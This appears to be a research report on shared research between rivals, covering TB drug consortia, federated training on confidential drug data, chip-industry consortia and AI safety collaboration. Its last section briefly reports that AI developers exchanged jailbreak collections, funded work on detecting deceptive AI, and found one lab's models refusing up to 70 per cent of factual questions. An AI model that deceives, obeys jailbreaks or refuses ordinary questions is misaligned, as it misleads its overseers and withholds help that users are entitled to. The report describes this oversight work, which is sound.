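Doctors treat TB with several drugs at once because bacteria that survive one drug will usually die from another. A company with a single new TB drug therefore needs other companies' drugs to combine with it. *From Patient to Molecule* (2019) points out that the best combination will probably include drugs from different organisations. McKenna counted 22 drugs in clinical development in 2025, which could form 7,315 combinations of four.

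In 2011 several companies and the TB Alliance agreed to share information about their TB drugs to look for good combinations. Partners that wanted to jointly develop a combination had to sign a separate contract setting out their rights, according to BioPharm International's *Alliance Between Pharma and Nonprofits to Speed Development of Tuberculosis Therapies* (2011).

The partners in the Project to Accelerate New Treatments for Tuberculosis (PAN-TB) include the Gates Foundation, GSK, Otsuka, the TB Alliance and Johnson & Johnson's Janssen. They share data on how drug combinations perform in mice, including whether the infection returns after treatment stops. C-Path's *TB Platform for the Project to Accelerate New Treatments for Tuberculosis (PAN-TB)* also offers these data to outside researchers. In August 2022, PAN-TB took two four-drug combinations into phase II under a joint development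 agreement (Sami, 2022, *Private-public tuberculosis collaboration advances two new NCEs to phase II*). Both contained Janssen's bedaquiline, Otsuka's quabodepistat, and sutezolid, which the TB Alliance was developing with Sequella. One combination added the TB Alliance's pretomanid, and the other added Otsuka's delamanid.

The organisers planned to enrol 514 patients but stopped after 93, because early results gave little hope of a cure in three months. McKenna gives the number of patients who no longer had detectable bacteria:

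| Treatment | After two months | At the end of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New combination with pretomanid | 5 of 18 | 7 of 16 |
| New combination with delamanid | 5 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Standard treatment | 6 of 17 | 7 of 11 |

These groups are too small to rank the treatments, and an unusually large share of the patients were severely ill. Still, a treatment meant to work in half the time should have cleared the bacteria noticeably faster. The joint agreement let the partners learn this from one trial instead of each finding it out separately.

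UNITE4TB, a European project launched in 2021 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, compares many drug combinations at once. According to the project's own account, *UNITE4TB*, a drug can join once its owner has early trial data on its dose and effect. The organisers test it in one or more combinations, then drop, change or promote each combination as results come in.

The first stage of the project's main trial included 401 patients in five countries. idw's *Tuberkulose* (2026), a German press release, reports that the team chose two of ten combinations for the next stage:

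- **Ganfeborole**, from GSK, with bedaquiline, pretomanid and the older antibiotic moxifloxacin. There was an 83 per cent probability that it fought the bacteria better than the standard treatment.
- **BTZ-043**, which German public research institutes discovered and are developing, with bedaquiline, delamanid and moxifloxacin. The probability was 99 per cent.

These probabilities come from the fall in bacteria over the first 12 weeks, which only roughly predicts who will stay cured. In an earlier trial, Otsuka gave patients quabodepistat, bedaquiline and delamanid for four months. They did as well as patients on standard treatment by the end of the course, but fewer had a good outcome six months later. UNITE4TB's next stage will therefore follow patients after they stop taking the drugs. *Tuberkulose* (idw, 2026), a release from the developers of BTZ-043, states that patients will take the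 combination containing their drug for 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 weeks, to find the shortest course that gives a lasting cure. By late November, 70 of a planned 440 patients had joined this stage.

University College London leads the trial. Drug companies had refused to let a university sponsor EPAD's planned Alzheimer's trial, because the result might decide a valuable drug's future. GSK had much less money at stake in TB, and it needed the other drugs to make a complete treatment.

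New drugs also have to compete with better uses of existing ones. Treatment Action Group's *Research Round Up* (2026) reports that four months of bedaquiline, delamanid and two older drugs worked as well as the standard six-month treatment. A combination containing a new drug will have to be shorter, safer or cheaper than the four-month treatment to be worth adopting.

### How licences keep drugs affordable

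A drug developed through shared research may still be too expensive for the patients who need it. Funders try to prevent this by attaching access conditions to their grants before anyone knows whether the drug works. A developer typically has to supply poorer countries at an affordable price or license other manufacturers to do so. Competition among several licensed manufacturers should lower the price. The TB Alliance, for instance, has licensed pretomanid to more than one manufacturer.

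Licences can also let a second developer work on a drug. The Medicines Patent Pool (2020), a non-profit that obtains patent licences and passes them on, records that in 2017 it licensed patents on combinations containing sutezolid to the TB Alliance. The licence was non-exclusive, so the pool could license other developers too. This reduces the risk that a useful drug will go unused because one owner loses interest. PAN-TB's trial of sutezolid stopped early, but in November 2026 a separate trial, panTB-HM, showed that sutezolid with bedaquiline and pretomanid could shorten treatment from six months to four.

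Bedaquiline is in all the leading combinations described here, so a strict licence on a new partner drug would do little to make a combination affordable if bedaquiline remained expensive. In 2023, after pressure from campaigners, Johnson & Johnson said that it would not enforce its patents on bedaquiline in 134 low- and middle-income countries. This promise removed an obstacle that the developers of the other drugs could not have removed themselves.

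### Dependence on a few donors

The later stages cost far more than screening. The TBDA started with less than $20 million, while UNITE4TB has a budget of about €185 million and was still in phase II five years after it began. Companies cannot expect to earn such sums back from TB drugs. The World Health Organization (2025) found that companies provided only 9 per cent of the money for TB research in 2023, while philanthropy provided 24 per cent and the American NIH alone provided 34 per cent.

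American cuts and suspensions in 2025 therefore interrupted trials in several countries. McKenna reports that one study of pretomanid in children paused after enrolling 27 participants, short of the minimum of 36. Another, on delamanid dosing in young children, followed them for 30 weeks instead of the planned 90. It produced useful dosing results but no data on longer-term safety. The NIH later released some of the money. In June 2026, however, GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) warned that trials like a recent NIH-funded success against drug-resistant TB might become rarer.

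Access licences and shared data do not protect a project from losing its funder. UNITE4TB kept recruiting because its money came from the European Union and its partners. The Gates Foundation has also continued to pay for new drug combinations. Gates Foundation's *Global* (2026) lists a two-year grant of about $9 million from April 2026. That is small compared with the cost of a large trial, and relying more on the foundation would replace one dominant donor with another.

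### An open project in a large market

The COVID Moonshot applied the open approach to a disease that rich countries would pay heavily to treat. It began in March 2020, after a British laboratory published images of small molecules attached to a protein that the coronavirus needs to multiply. The organisers invited anyone to design a better molecule and received more than 18,000 designs. They had more than 2,400 compounds made and tested, and published the results without seeking patents.

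Companies that kept their research private reached patients first. Pfizer, which already had a molecule from its research on the 2003 SARS outbreak, won authorisation in December 2021 for Paxlovid, a drug that blocks the same protein the Moonshot targeted. Pfizer sold almost $19 billion of the drug the following year. The Moonshot relied on donated work and charitable funding, including £8 million from the Wellcome Trust for tests before human trials, and none of its molecules had reached patients when it published its main results in 2023.

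The Moonshot's scientists say the Japanese firm Shionogi used some of their published structures in designing ensitrelvir, which Japan approved for emergency use in 2022. Shionogi could patent and sell its own molecule without owing the volunteers anything.

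## Training shared models on confidential drug data, 2019 to 2026

In fields more profitable than TB, drug companies keep most of their molecules and measurements secret and have patented only a small part of them. Machine learning has given them a new reason to combine these records. Chemists use models to predict whether a molecule will act on a target, harm the heart or break down too quickly in the body, so that they make and test fewer molecules that will fail. A model usually predicts better when trained on more examples, and each company has measured different molecules.

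Federated learning trains one model on data from several owners while each owner keeps its data. Copying all the data to one computer would be simplest, but whoever ran that computer could read it all.

### How MELLODDY trained a model on ten companies' data

Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Janssen and Novartis, tried federated learning in the MELLODDY project from 2019 to 2022. The project was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, so the companies matched the EU's money. Its budget was about €18 million. Universities and technology companies also took part.

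Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe how it worked. The model was a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn a description of a molecule into predictions. All the companies shared the first part, called the trunk, which learned combinations of chemical features that matter in many laboratory tests. Each company had its own second part, the head, which predicted the results of that company's tests. Training went as follows:

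1. Each company prepared its data on its own premises, using the same software and manual as the others. It turned every molecule into a fingerprint, a list of the small chemical fragments the molecule contains, and removed the names of its tests and targets.
2. It put the fingerprints and test results in its own secure cloud account, and they never left that account.
3. It ran the model on a small batch of these data, compared the predictions with the real results, and calculated how each weight should change to reduce the errors.
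4. It changed the weights in its head privately. It disguised the proposed changes to the trunk and sent them to a central server.
5. The server added up all ten companies' changes and sent back the total, which each company used to update its copy of the trunk.
6. The companies repeated steps 3 to 5 until the model stopped improving, typically after about 20 passes through the data.

Each company ended up with the same trunk and its own head, which no other company had seen. A company with few measurements of one type of molecule could benefit from a rival's many measurements without learning which tests the rival had run.

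### What a shared model can give away

The companies disguised their changes to the trunk because an attacker can use such changes to work out what data produced them. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular molecule was in the training data. A drug company that succeeded could learn that a rival was working on that molecule. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, adapted several attacks to test the risk. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, membership inference was more than 90 per cent accurate when the attacker could see one company's changes.

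MELLODDY's main defence was secure aggregation, which lets a server add up numbers without seeing them. Suppose companies A, B and C want to change a weight by 5, −2 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one company adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 40, A and C choose 15, and B and C choose 70, then A sends 60, B sends 28 and C sends −82. None of these numbers reveals anything useful to the server on its own, but they add up to 6, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel. In MELLODDY, each company also added another number that only the companies knew, so the server could not read the total either.

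A company could still attack the shared trunk and learn that one of the other nine had used a molecule, but not which one. If a company left partway through, its rivals could compare the trunk before and after to try to tell which molecules it had used. Oldenhof and colleagues suggested contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups. The project also considered differential privacy, which gives provable protection, but it made the predictions unacceptably worse.

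The risk assessment assumed that companies would be curious about each other's data but would follow the procedure. It argued that a company would have little reason to sabotage the model with false data, because doing so would probably harm its own predictions most. An outside security firm audited the platform, and at least three drug companies had to review any later change to the code.

Finished models can also leak their training data. In *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) tried to identify training molecules using only the models' outputs. One model was trained on 859 molecules to predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. A single attack identified 23 of these molecules without any false alarms, while guessing would have found about two. Combining two attacks identified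 53.

Of the 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the less common class, those that do not reach the brain. This pattern worries drug companies because their rarest results are often the most valuable, such as the few molecules in a large collection that act on a target. Models leaked less when they were trained on more data or represented molecules as networks of atoms instead of fingerprints. MELLODDY used fingerprints, but it had millions of molecules and kept the heads private. Attackers must already have a molecule in mind, so this method can confirm a suspicion but cannot by itself produce a list of a rival's compounds.

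### How much the predictions improved

The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that the companies used more than 2.6 billion measurements, covering over 21 million molecules and 40,000 laboratory tests. Most came from quick screens at a single concentration. Only about 100 million came from the more careful tests the companies used to judge the models.

All ten companies got better predictions from the shared models than from models trained only on their own data. The shared models typically closed 4 per cent of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when predicting whether a molecule was active, and 2 per cent when estimating how active it was. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on the first task. A model that scored 0.70 would have risen to about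 0.71.

The gains were much larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Every company runs these tests whatever disease it works on, so the companies' data from them probably had more in common. Adding more data continued to help, but by less each time.

Oldenhof and colleagues also reported that the typical shared model could make confident predictions about a 10 per cent wider range of molecules. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a chemist who joined some of the project's earliest discussions, notes that most of the new confident predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. Chemists can still use these to decide what not to make. The companies said they planned to use the models in their own research, but the models' better scores do not show that the companies found better drugs.

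People who followed the project disagree about whether it treated large contributors fairly. Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed a little gained more. The review *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* says that large contributors also benefited. Both can be right, since a company that already has a lot of data has less to learn from other companies' data.

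### OpenFold3 and private protein structures

MELLODDY's model did not use any information about the shape of the target protein. Google DeepMind trained its structure model, AlphaFold, to predict protein shapes from the public Protein Data Bank. Newer models also predict how a small molecule fits into a protein, but they have had few relevant examples to train on. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 structures in the database contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have thousands more structures in their own files.

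Apheris (2025), a Berlin company that sells federated learning software, announced in March 2025 that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson would refine one of these newer models, OpenFold3, on their private structures. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University had developed OpenFold3 as open-source software. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined the project that October.

The companies had to agree on a common data format without seeing one another's data. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the training, which used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for nearly a month. Each round could finish only when all five companies had sent their updates, so one slow network connection delayed everyone.

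Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the results. The companies trained the model on 20,167 structures and tested it on another 1,056 that they had held back:

| | OpenFold3 before | OpenFold3 after |
|---|---|---|
| Good prediction of where the protein and molecule meet | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Molecule in the correct position | 28.9% | 46.8% |

The refined model beat the best public model tested by 10 or 11 percentage points. It also beat every version refined on a single company's structures, so the use of private data does not fully explain the improvement. The gain was much larger than MELLODDY's, although the two projects measured different things. The model still put the molecule in the wrong position more than half the time.

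The participating companies own the refined model, and only they receive it. The network has nine members, but each gets only the models from projects it joins. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes a report in *Nature* that there were no plans to release the model to outsiders. Amsen wrote that the training would improve the public tool for everyone, which does not fit the ownership terms Apheris describes.

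Sharing a complete model may also carry more risk than sharing MELLODDY's trunk. The group has only five companies, so a member that detects a rival's molecule has four possible owners to consider. Apheris says it attacks the finished models to check that they do not leak confidential data. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson were confident enough to start a second project with AstraZeneca to train a model that predicts how tightly molecules bind to proteins.

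### LIGAND-AI makes new data for everyone

Federated learning cannot provide data that no company has. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) points to an industry-wide shortage of data on how drugs behave in living bodies and whether they help patients. Companies have also studied some kinds of molecule and protein far more than others. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY and co-wrote the study of leaks from finished models, told Amsen that it might be better for companies to generate data together and publish it.

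AstraZeneca is doing this in LIGAND-AI, which Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) lead as part of Target 2035. SGC's *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery* (2026) announced the project in January with 18 partners in nine countries. They include Novo Nordisk, IBM, several universities and Enamine, which sells molecules for drug research. The project has more than €60 million for five years, partly from the Innovative Health Initiative.

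As in the wider Target 2035 plan, the partners will test thousands of human proteins, publish all the results and invite outsiders to compete in predicting which molecules bind. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, they aim to find starting points for drugs against more than 500 proteins.

OpenBind, a similar project led by the British research facility Diamond Light Source, hopes to eventually publish half a million structures of proteins with molecules attached. In August 2026 it released its first open model and 717 new structures (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The five companies had trained OpenFold3 on about 28 times as many structures.

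### What companies and outsiders get from each approach

Federated learning is cheaper than generating new data because the companies have already paid for the data they use. MELLODDY spent $1.19 million on computing in its third year, the year of its largest training run. At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, the month of training for OpenFold3 would have cost about $230,000, not counting staff and software. LIGAND-AI's €60 million has to cover proteins, molecules and laboratory work, but the project will produce data that anyone can reuse to train better models.

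Only members receive the refined OpenFold3, so outsiders cannot free ride on it. Members still can, by contributing little data or poor data, and secure aggregation makes this harder to detect because it hides what each company's data added to the model. Oldenhof and colleagues concluded that methods for measuring contributions privately were at an early stage. The OpenFold3 project required each company to meet the same data standard and take part in every round, and each contributed several thousand structures. Eli Lilly instead screens applicants to TuneLab, a platform that lets other companies use some of Lilly's models if Lilly can train the models on their data. It interviews applicants about the quality of their science and had accepted only about 50 of more than 600 by April 2026.

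LIGAND-AI allows free riding, as the Structural Genomics Consortium always has. Companies outside the project may combine its data with private data that they never publish. The project's public funding makes this easier for participating companies to accept.

Outside scientists will find LIGAND-AI's work much easier to check than the refined OpenFold3. They can look for errors in LIGAND-AI's data, train their own models and compare the results. Nobody outside the five companies can repeat the main test of the refined OpenFold3, because the 1,056 structures are secret. Apheris, which published the scores, also sells the software. However, the companies have good reason to check the model carefully, since they will rely on it to choose which molecules to make.

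Non-members gain little from the federated projects except the methods. MELLODDY published much of its code, and Apheris fixed a fault in Nvidia's free federated learning software that would have crashed long training runs. LIGAND-AI could help university scientists and small companies far more, especially with proteins that large companies have neglected. But the data will take years to produce, and even a very good model would speed up only part of drug development. Aled Edwards of the Structural Genomics Consortium told Amsen that such tools might cut the first year of a 10- to 20-year process to six months.

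## Why the line between shared and private research moved

Chip makers have changed their minds more than once about sharing manufacturing processes. Most of SEMATECH's members refused to share theirs in the late 1980s, but by 2004 several companies were developing complete processes together. Infineon (2004) announced that Samsung was joining Infineon, IBM and Chartered at IBM's site in East Fishkill, New York, to work on the 65-nanometre node. In 2007 Infineon reported that the partners, now including Freescale, would continue to 32 nanometres. The companies that make the most advanced chips have since gone back to developing their processes separately.

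The table compares the boundaries that different consortia drew.

| Consortium | Dates | Shared | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project | 1976–1980 | Research on silicon, testing and pattern-drawing machines | Chip designs and production lines |
| SEMATECH | 1987–2015 | Some processes at first, then mainly suppliers' machines | Most members' processes |
| imec programmes | from the early 1990s | General results on materials and processes | Each partner's adaptation of them |
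| International 300mm Initiative | from 1995 | Standards and tests for new machines | Suppliers' improvements to the machines |
| EUV LLC | from 1997 | Proof that EUV lithography works | Members' factories |
| IBM's process alliance | early 2000s–2014 | Complete manufacturing processes | Chip designs |
| SNP Consortium | 1999–2001 | Map of genetic differences | Drugs and tests |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | from 2003 | Protein structures, later also chemical probes | Drugs based on them |
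| C-Path's Alzheimer's coalition | from 2008 | Records of placebo patients | Records of treated patients |
| TB Drug Accelerator | from 2012 | Compounds and test results, within the group | Compounds their owners chose not to reveal |
| MELLODDY | 2019–2022 | Part of a trained model | The data and the rest of the model |
| LIGAND-AI | from 2026 | New data on which molecules bind to proteins | Companies' existing data |

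Drug companies began to share chemical probes they had usually kept private, while chip makers stopped sharing their leading processes. The industry's age cannot explain why chip makers shared processes and then stopped, because an industry only gets older.

The idea works better when applied to one technology instead of a whole industry. Kapoor and McGrath (2014), in *Unmasking the interplay between technology evolution and R&D collaboration*, used more than 12,000 conference papers to trace the development of deep ultraviolet lithography, the method that preceded EUV. They argue that the balance between in-house and joint research and the mix of partners both change as a technology emerges, grows and matures. Maturity may matter, but something else must have changed as well, because the IBM alliance developed its 32-nanometre process jointly before production began, while companies later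 developed newer processes alone at the same stage.

Ham and colleagues point to crises. Japan's VLSI project, SEMATECH and a Japanese consortium of 1996 all began when the country's chip makers were losing ground or feared they soon would. This helps explain when companies join forces, but not what they agree to share. Four other explanations address that more directly, and each has a finding that would count against it:

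- Research becomes too expensive for one company. This would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if costs kept rising while companies went back to working alone.
- Know-how moves to suppliers that sell to everyone. It would count against this if companies became more secretive while buying the same machines.
- Regulators demand evidence that no company can produce alone. It would count against this if companies shared just as much where no regulator was involved, or refused to share evidence that they could not produce alone.
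- Something companies use in their research starts or stops giving them an advantage. It would count against this if companies shared what still set them apart, or guarded what all their rivals already had.

### When research costs too much for one company

The switch to 300 mm wafers fits the cost explanation well. Ham and colleagues expected the new machines to cost more than $10 billion to develop, against about $1 billion for the 200 mm machines of the early 1980s. Intel had led the move to 150 mm wafers and IBM the move to 200 mm. Each had bought test wafers, subsidised suppliers and promised to buy their machines. People at both companies said that getting the machines first had not been worth it, and a former IBM engineer called the experience a "fiasco".

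In 1995 and 1996, more than 20 chip makers formed two consortia, the International 300mm Initiative in Texas and Selete in Japan, to share the work on 300 mm wafers. They agreed to accept two systems for carrying the wafers between machines, whereas the industry had used ten for 200 mm wafers.

It is harder to explain why companies shared less of the work on the most advanced processes even as it became more expensive. Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, estimates that the cost of developing a process has risen by close to 30 per cent with each node, which would nearly quadruple it over five nodes. In 2014 GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other companies, dropped its own 14-nanometre process and licensed Samsung's. SemiAccurate's *Global Foundries and Samsung sync up 14nm processes* (2014) declared the IBM alliance's common manufacturing platform dead. According to the Hoover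 Institution, by 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nanometres on a commercial scale.

Costs rose, but the surviving companies also had more sales to spread them over. Suppose a process costs $4 billion to develop. For each of eight companies with annual sales of $10 billion, that is 40 per cent of sales, so they have a strong reason to share the cost. If two of them take over all the others' business, each has annual sales of $40 billion, and the process costs 10 per cent of that. Each can now pay for it alone, and the only company left to share with is its competitor.

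Hutcheson says the industry overcame an earlier rise in research costs by collaborating and consolidating, but he sees little room for more consolidation. Research for the coming 7-angstrom (0.7-nanometre) node may cost $8 billion to $10 billion. If costs keep rising faster than sales, the remaining companies may have to share research again or ask for subsidies.

Cost is a poor guide to what drug companies share, although high costs give them a reason to look for partners. Garry Neil estimated at the Institute of Medicine workshop session *Toward Developing a Cultural, Legal, and Behavioral Framework for Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) that developing a drug costs $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. Much of that money goes to the large final trials, which companies keep to themselves in profitable diseases. Cost also does not explain the timing well. A speaker at a National Academies workshop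 showed that the number of new drugs per research dollar had been falling since 1970, more than two decades before Merck paid for public gene sequences.

### When suppliers sell the same machines to everyone

In the 1980s Japanese chip makers built much of their equipment themselves or had related companies build it. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, says this gave them better machines than their American rivals. By the late 1990s the machines had become too complex for chip makers to stay ahead in all of them, and suppliers had to sell worldwide to recover their development costs. Some people in Japan blamed the suppliers for passing know-how to foreign competitors. Fujimura blames the chip makers, who kept treating their suppliers as servants when they needed them as partners.

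SEMATECH's turn to suppliers fits this explanation, since its members bought largely the same machines. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes the new aims as more modest than the original but credits them with significant results.

Companies can buy the same machines and still keep secret how they use them. At the time of the VLSI project, the lithography machine largely determined how fine a chip's patterns could be, so rivals could work on it together without discussing the rest of their production. Later, the production steps came to depend on one another. To make copper wiring, for example, a factory cuts grooves in an insulating material, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. The copper and the insulator differ in hardness but have to wear down at the same rate, so engineers must choose the insulator and the polishing method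 together. Chip makers compete on how well they combine such steps. ASML sells EUV machines to all the leading chip makers, which develop the surrounding processes separately.

When genomics firms offered gene data to any company that would pay, drug companies funded a free alternative. Chip makers could not do the same with their suppliers' machines, because somebody has to build each one, whereas anyone can copy published gene data at almost no cost.

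Suppliers also have to gain from the arrangement. By mid-1998 they had spent an estimated $4 billion on 300 mm equipment, but a slump in the chip market and improvements to 200 mm factories had delayed demand for it. Ham and colleagues found that the suppliers that had followed the chip makers' timetable, spending $25 million or more on each machine, were hit hardest. The International 300mm Initiative had shifted nearly all of this risk to suppliers, while Selete's members paid for more of the testing themselves. Suppliers were therefore wary of the later move to 450 mm.

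The Institute for Progress' *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) argues that the chip industry's ability to cooperate "has atrophied" as companies have specialised. The think tank was arguing for an ambitious national research center, but its point is a useful check on the supplier explanation. As companies specialise, they share more tools, but fewer of them see the whole process.

### When regulators want evidence

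Shared work on Alzheimer's trials fits the regulatory explanation, because regulators are more likely to accept a measure of decline tested on many companies' patients. Rules can also lead companies to cooperate when they rarely would by choice. Marcia Eisenberg told the Institute of Medicine that medical testing companies share standards for reporting results, often because the government requires it. LabCorp had rarely, if ever, started a joint project voluntarily, and Eisenberg thought regulators could push the companies to do more.

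However, chip makers shared a great deal without a comparable regulator. Regulators' demand for evidence also did not persuade companies to give up control of their trials to EPAD. Regulation therefore helps explain why drug companies share measures and placebo data, but it explains less about where they stop sharing. It also cannot explain why chip makers stopped developing processes together.

### When something gains or loses its competitive value

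Companies might share whatever no longer gives them an advantage. Testing this explanation requires judging the advantage separately from the decision to share, because otherwise the explanation is true by definition. One sign of whether knowledge gives a company an advantage is where the company makes its money. IBM and AT&T, the SEMATECH members most willing to share manufacturing knowledge, did not depend on selling chips.

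Customers' preferences are another sign. The IBM alliance's common process let customers have the same chip made in different companies' factories. According to *GlobalFoundries licenses Samsung process tech, grants AMD access to FinFETs* (2014), alliance members admitted in 2013 that their methods were diverging because customers preferred customised manufacturing. That suggests differences between processes had become a selling point. But SemiAccurate reported in 2014 that customers had demanded a second supplier for their 14-nanometre chips, which they got when GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's process. Different customers may have wanted different things, and those who wanted two suppliers did not need them to do research together.

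Old drug data gained value in a different way. A measurement showing that a molecule does not work is of little use once a company has abandoned the project, but thousands of such measurements can help train a model. In 2010 Eli Lilly's Stephen Eck told the Institute of Medicine workshop that companies could easily share their in-house software tools because this carried "no competitive disadvantage". But by 2026 Lilly was asking for data in return for access to the models on its TuneLab platform. Unlike the software Eck probably had in mind, these models get much of their value from the data they were trained on.

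In MELLODDY, companies cooperated more closely over these data than before, even though the data had become more valuable and they had never published most of it. The higher value gave each company a stronger reason to protect its own data, but also to want its rivals'. Federated training let companies benefit from each other's data while protecting their own, at least in part. Whether companies share something therefore also depends on whether they can use it jointly without revealing it.

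### How members negotiate the boundary

Randy Goodall of SEMATECH said in *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, an article in Silicon Semiconductor, that the first challenge in managing a consortium was agreeing on the boundary between shared and private research. The next was deciding how far ahead of production the shared research should be. Members commonly debated whether it should be ten years or 18 to 24 months.

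imec uses different rules for different distances. Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2013), in *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems*, describe three stages:

| Time until products reach the market | Who does the research |
|---|---|
| 8 to 15 years | imec and universities |
| 3 to 8 years | imec and groups of companies |
| 2 to 3 years | imec and one company at a time |

Japan's consortia divided research in a similar way. MIRAI studied materials for chips two or more generations ahead, Selete worked on the next generation, and ASPLA on the current one. Fujimura found that companies exchanged information more readily in MIRAI because its research was so far from production. Most chip makers in Selete and ASPLA continued to develop their own processes in parallel. A Selete engineer said in 2003 that the leading companies were ahead of the consortium and would use its processes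 only if their own failed, although weaker companies would use them.

Dividing the work by distance also caused problems. MIRAI was choosing new insulating materials while Selete designed transistors that would use them, but each choice depended on the other. Although the two consortia were in the same building, their researchers learned of each other's results only at open seminars and conferences, and they ended up doing much the same research.

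Goodall thought the most rewarding cooperation was on current production, which seems to contradict the experience of imec and Japan. The difference probably lies in what the companies shared. SEMATECH's members could compare electricity bills and adjust a supplier's pumps without revealing how they combined the steps of their processes. Companies can cooperate more easily on work close to production when that work isn't what distinguishes them from their competitors.

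Members also have to decide whether some of them may run projects without the rest. Goodall said a consortium must allow this because not every project interests everyone. imec goes further by negotiating a separate contract with each partner. In one programme on insulating materials, all the partners received the general findings, but only each material's owner learned how well it performed. An equipment maker can also test a new machine in a private laboratory at imec, whose staff carry out all the other steps on the test wafers. Leten and colleagues say such terms encourage companies to join, though two of the five authors were imec managers.

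Aidan Power told the Institute of Medicine that a few years earlier Pfizer would have considered chemistry and product quality competitive. By 2010 companies were interested in proposals that covered part of this area, although some people still objected. Eck suggested that a neutral third party might have to decide which materials to release. Barrett (2023), in *Precompetitive Collaboration Now and in the Future*, similarly argues that collaborations need a convener to help set their scope, particularly as they change. imec can act as a convener more easily than a chip maker could, because it sells no chips and does not compete with its partners.

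## Proposals for a shared alignment research consortium, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have no neutral research centre like imec, where rivals pay for shared work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlined an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to the most advanced models. Ho and colleagues foresaw that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, and that the companies might not trust outsiders with their models. Developers have since set up smaller arrangements, most of which exchange information or fund outside research.

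### What AI developers already do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. By comparison, a large member of SEMATECH paid up to $15 million a year. None of the Forum's four programmes is specifically about alignment. They cover biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks.

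The Forum's founders and several philanthropists also created the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. In its first round it gave $4 million to 12 recipients, some of whom were working on how to detect deceptive behaviour in AI. In November 2025 it gave another 11 recipients more than $5.2 million.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that defining the agreement's scope took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It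 also reported that they had used the agreement to develop shared test data for prompts that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary, and the update does not give the number of exchanges or how much each company contributed.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards so that the tests could examine the models' underlying behaviour. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful.

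Governments have organised two larger efforts. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department launched an AI safety consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other bodies to help develop guidelines and tests. In June 2025 the department narrowed the focus of the institute that ran the consortium to standards and national security, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests advanced models under agreements with individual developers, but the consortium's current role is unclear.

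Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. Its backers include the Canadian government, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and charities. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026, which raised the fund to about £27 million. The first 60 grants went to researchers in eight countries.

None of these is a joint research programme like SEMATECH's. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund make grants, much as chip companies fund universities through the Semiconductor Research Corporation. The Forum exchanges information and writes guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic studied each other's models in parallel, without a shared team or budget.

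Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan in September 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The authority would need good tests, but nobody has announced that it will do research to create them.

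### What earlier consortia suggest for the design

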